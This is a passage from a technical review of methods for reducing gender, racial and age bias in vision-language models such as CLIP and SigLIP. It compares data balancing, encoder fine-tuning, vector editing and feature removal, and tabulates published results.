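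Alabdulmohsin and colleagues detected perceived gender and occupation separately in images and captions, then removed the correlations between gender and occupation, whether each appeared in the image or the caption. A caption that says "he" therefore counts even if the person's gender isn't visible in the image. They kept about 90% of the image-caption pairs.

A second version of the data also removed correlations between gender and "proxies" suggested by a language model, such as computers and briefcases. As in the cooking example, CLIP might otherwise link pilots to men even in balanced data, because cockpits look like other machinery, which appears more often with men in other images.

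Each model saw a billion pairs from WebLI, a web dataset. Some models saw only original or only balanced data. Others switched from one to the other after 10% or 90% of the training. The two biases responded differently:

| | Representation bias | Association bias |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Preference for "man" or "woman" across 8,000 ImageNet images | Difference between men and women in scores for occupations, on three sets of photographs |
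| Balancing gender and occupation | Reduced the bias | Reduced the bias |
| Balancing proxies too | Helped, especially in models with larger vectors and more training | Made balancing less effective |
| Timing | The last data seen mattered most, even if they were only 10% of the training | The total time on balanced data mattered, whether it came first or last |

The proxies probably weakened the effect on association bias because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the conditions at once. Balancing more attributes can therefore leave the original attribute less balanced.

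A short period of fine-tuning can correct a model's general preference for "man", but it has less effect on the link between men and particular occupations. Longer training on the original data also strengthened that link. Fine-tuning CLIP on SocialCounterfactuals reduced MaxSkew on real photographs by only 12% to 19%, which fits this pattern, although the measures differ.

Balancing from the start didn't remove the association either. In a larger experiment, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but uses a different loss, on 10 billion examples. They filtered out poorly matched captions and compared the original data with data balanced for occupations and proxies. They then tested which of two people, one man and one woman, the model matched to a given occupation. The table gives the percentage-point difference between how often the model chose each gender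 for the most biased occupation.

| Training data | FairFace | UTKFace | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Balanced | 29.9 | 33.7 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, the original model chose the same gender about 69% of the time for its most biased occupation, and the balanced one about 65%. The bias fell by 12% to 28% across the three datasets. Artifacts in generated images can't explain the remaining bias, because the researchers only removed real pairs.

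Balancing didn't make the CLIP models significantly worse at recognizing gender. It improved their image classification on average but made retrieval worse. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attribute this to the loss of images of people, who appear in over 40% of COCO's retrieval images but in few ImageNet ones. SigLIP improved at both tasks. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO images with a correct caption among the top five results rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. They recommend balancing data from the start of training and combining this with other methods.

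### Bias in the image and text encoders

CLIP's answers depend on two encoders, and weakening a stereotype in one can leave it in the other. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each encoder while keeping the other fixed. They judged the encoder whose fine-tuning reduced the gender gap more to have been the more biased one.

They classed captioned celebrity faces as stereotypical or counter-stereotypical for their gender, based on bangs, beard, smile, age and glasses, and fine-tuned CLIP on the counter-stereotypical ones. They then tested how accurately the model identified gender in VisoGender's photographs of people at work. The table gives accuracy in percent and the published gaps in percentage points.

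| Encoders fine-tuned | One person: men | Women | Gap | Two people: men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91 | 97 | 6 | 41 | 65 | 30 |
| Text | 91 | 97 | 5 | 48 | 65 | 17 |
| Image | 97 | 97 | 0 | 54 | 62 | 8 |
| Both | 97 | 97 | 0 | 60 | 66 | 7 |

Fine-tuning the image encoder narrowed the gap more in both settings. The accuracies in the same row imply that the original model's gap with two people should be 24 points, which would make the improvement smaller. Kavuri and colleagues instead report more bias on the text side for PaliGemma 2, a VLM that generates text, so new images may help that model less.

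The results also depended on the training examples. A second method used about a third of the data, chosen by similarity to counter-stereotypical examples. With one person in the photograph, this method left a gap of 3 points after fine-tuning the image encoder and 7 after fine-tuning the text encoder. It achieved little with two people in the photograph, where the gap was 27 points after fine-tuning the image encoder and 34 after fine-tuning both.

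The evidence for the gaps is stronger than the evidence for which encoder is more biased. Training on faces may have made the image encoder better at recognizing men without weakening any link between gender and occupation. The test also measures a gap between groups, not a stereotyped association.

Correcting one encoder can also damage the match between images and text, as Zhang and colleagues found with methods that edit CLIP's vectors. These are their results for gender on one version of CLIP:

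| Method | Vectors edited | MaxSkew on FairFace | ImageNet accuracy | Correct caption in top five | Correct image in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 0.218 | 68.3% | 96.4% | 85.5% |
| Biased-prompts | Text | 0.161 | 65.1% | 94.3% | 86.1% |
| CLIP-clip | The same entries in both | 0.103 | 68.0% | 95.4% | 83.0% |
| Joint method | Both, after aligning their biases | 0.080 | 68.1% | 96.6% | 84.3% |

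The text-only method lost over 3 points of ImageNet accuracy and reduced bias the least. When used to reduce age bias, it raised MaxSkew from 0.657 to 0.777. The joint method estimates the part of each vector that carries the bias, trains these parts to be similar for images and text, and then subtracts them. Its training also pushes captions that differ only in a word like "male" or "female" toward the same meaning after the subtraction.

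The evidence that the two sides need to be aligned first is weaker. Without the alignment step, the joint method still reached a gender MaxSkew of 0.095 and an ImageNet accuracy of 67.8%. Without training on paired captions, gender MaxSkew was 0.167, so most of the reduction in gender bias came from the captions. For age, however, removing the alignment step left MaxSkew at 0.691, above the original 0.657.

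Fine-tuning on image-caption pairs is less likely to cause this damage than editing vectors, because the training continues to match images with their captions. The risk is greater if a developer fine-tunes only one encoder or uses the same few captions for thousands of generated images. Testing ordinary retrieval before and after training would reveal the damage.

### Attributes that nobody balanced

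Reducing gender bias can leave racial bias in place or change its form. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* with 374 words covering areas such as crime, occupations and religion. For each word, they retrieved the 100 closest faces from FairFace and measured how evenly the faces were divided among groups. An even division scores 1. For gender, a list of 80 men and 20 women would score 0.72.

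In a comparison of four CLIP models, DebiasCLIP, which was trained to reduce gender bias, had the least gender bias but the most racial bias. OpenCLIP, trained on public web data, had the least racial bias and the most gender bias.

The original CLIP linked the words "ambitious" and "rich" more strongly to East Asian people than to White people. DebiasCLIP linked them much more strongly to White people. The gap between White men and White women narrowed for these words, but "terrorist" became more strongly linked to Middle Eastern men and less strongly to Middle Eastern women. An average over all men and all women could hide these changes.

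Hamidieh and colleagues show that low gender bias can coexist with high racial bias, but their comparison doesn't prove that gender debiasing caused the increase in racial bias, because DebiasCLIP and the original CLIP used image encoders of different designs. DebiasCLIP was also debiased through adversarial training of its text prompts, not balanced data, so the comparison doesn't show that adding images of women would worsen racial bias.

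CLIP stores information about several attributes in overlapping parts of its vectors, which is one reason to expect some interaction. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* identified the 100 entries, out of 512, that were most useful for predicting each attribute. Gender and race shared 37 of these entries, and gender and age shared 31, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Age and race shared 20, so those two showed no unusual overlap.

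Editing only those entries did little. After replacing the 100 entries most useful for predicting gender, a simple classifier could still identify gender with 94% accuracy, down from 95%. Removing ten directions that run across many entries was more effective, but its side effects depended on the attribute:

| Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy | Age accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
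| None | 95% | 71% | 60% |
| Ten for gender | 59% | 71% | 60% |
| Ten for age | 55% | 31% | 30% |

Removing gender information barely affected the information about race and age, but removing age information also removed much of the information about gender and race. These figures measure what a classifier can recover from the vectors, not which stereotypes CLIP applies. They still show that the effect of debiasing one attribute on another is hard to predict and has to be measured.

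A developer who adds female doctors should therefore compare racial and age bias before and after, as well as gender bias.

### Better scores without less stereotyping

A gender-bias score can improve because the model mentions gender less often. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) encountered this problem with generative VLMs in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*. In-context learning means putting a few examples, here captioned images, into the prompt before asking about a new image. It involves no training, so these results apply to augmentation only by analogy.

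The researchers replaced the real photographs in the prompt with images that diffusion models had generated from the same captions. They then had the VLMs describe photographs of men and women from COCO. A description counted as wrong if it mentioned the wrong gender or both genders, and as correct if it mentioned no gender. The bias score was the difference between the error rates for men and women.

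The score improved with generated images, but most models also named gender less often. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that name a gender | 100 men, 100 women | 50 men, 50 women |
| Wrong gender named | 2 men, 10 women | 1 man, 5 women |
| Gap over all descriptions | 8 points | 4 points |
| Gap when gender is named | 8 points | 8 points |

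The overall gap halves here, but when the model names a gender, it is as likely as before to label a woman as a man. A model that always output "person" would have no gap. Neutral descriptions may be what a developer wants, but they don't show that the model has stopped associating gender with other things in the image.

Xiang and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap using only descriptions that named a gender. Their 32 comparisons covered four models, prompts with four or eight examples, examples showing only men or only women, and images from two generators. The gap shrank in 24 comparisons, grew in six and stayed the same in two. The largest reduction was in Phi-3.5-vision, from 2.5 to 1.6 points. Most of the other reductions were under 0.3 points, or about three photographs per gender in a test set with 1,065 of each.

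This suggests a small benefit beyond the drop in gender words, but doesn't fully separate the two effects. If a model stops naming gender in the photographs that are hardest for it, the descriptions that still name gender will contain fewer errors even if nothing else has changed. Comparing only photographs in which the model names gender both before and after debiasing would avoid this problem.

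Results from one task may not carry over to another. Without any examples in the prompt, MiniCPM-o 2.6 had almost no gender gap when describing COCO photographs. But when it had to choose between "his" and "her" for a person at work, its error rate was 27.5 points higher for women. After eight examples that showed only women, the error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. Standard measures of caption quality barely changed when bias did, so developers can't use them to detect such shifts.

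Selecting examples by similarity can also produce an unbalanced set from a balanced pool. Xiang and colleagues had CLIP pick the examples closest to each new photograph from a pool with equal numbers of men and women. For three of the six models, this left more bias than directly choosing equal numbers of each.

The test images can distort a bias score. Blurred backgrounds can do this, and *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* found that shifting the colors or hiding a random object also affected VLMs' answers. If the women in a test set mostly appear indoors and the men outdoors, a model that becomes less sensitive to backgrounds will appear less gender-biased. A change in how the model responds to color can also hide a real improvement.

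Matched test images help test for stereotypes that remain after balancing. When one image shows a man and the other shows a woman in the same scene, the model has fewer other differences to respond to. However, generated pairs can't replace tests on real photographs.

### Combining balanced data with changes to the representation

Balancing still reduced bias in the CLIP and SigLIP experiments, and it can be used with methods that change a model's internal features. Wang and colleagues, for example, combined it with adversarial training to make gender harder to detect in the classifier's features. The table gives amplification in points and mean average precision in percent.

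| Training | COCO: amplification | Precision | imSitu: amplification | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 9.9 | 58.2 | 20.5 | 41.0 |
| Balanced data | 10.4 | 48.2 | 21.6 | 34.6 |
| Original data, adversarial | 4.6 | 56.4 | 6.6 | 38.9 |
| Balanced data, adversarial | 2.5 | 43.7 | 4.6 | 30.8 |

Combining balanced data with adversarial training gave the lowest amplification on both datasets, but most of the improvement came from the adversarial training. Balancing reduced amplification by another 2 points and lowered precision by 8 to 13 points, largely because the researchers deleted so many photographs. Adding generated images might avoid that loss of precision, but this experiment didn't test it.

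Adversarial training did poorly in the CelebA comparisons, so its success here may not carry over to faces. It can also remove much more than the person's appearance. Meister and colleagues examined a version that hides parts of the image and found that 76.8% of the hidden pixels were in the background, which a classifier may need to recognize objects.

A newer approach finds and switches off the internal features that represent each group. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of the VLM's vectors as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The method finds features that are active for at least 90% of one group's images but not for other groups, sets the strongest to zero, converts the result back into a vector and blends it with the original. Applied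 to CLIP's image encoder, this reduced MaxSkew for gender from 0.219 to 0.142 on prompts with adjectives. In InternVL2, a generative VLM, it reduced the share of questions with significantly different answers for men and women by 40–50%, but general performance fell by 4 to 10 points. However, switching off random features in CLIP's image encoder reduced gender bias almost as much (MaxSkew of 0.141) as switching off the gender features (0.139). Much of the gain for gender may therefore come from rewriting the vectors rather than from which features are switched off, although the chosen features made a clear difference for age and race. The main experiments use existing models, so they don't show how much the method would add to training on balanced data.
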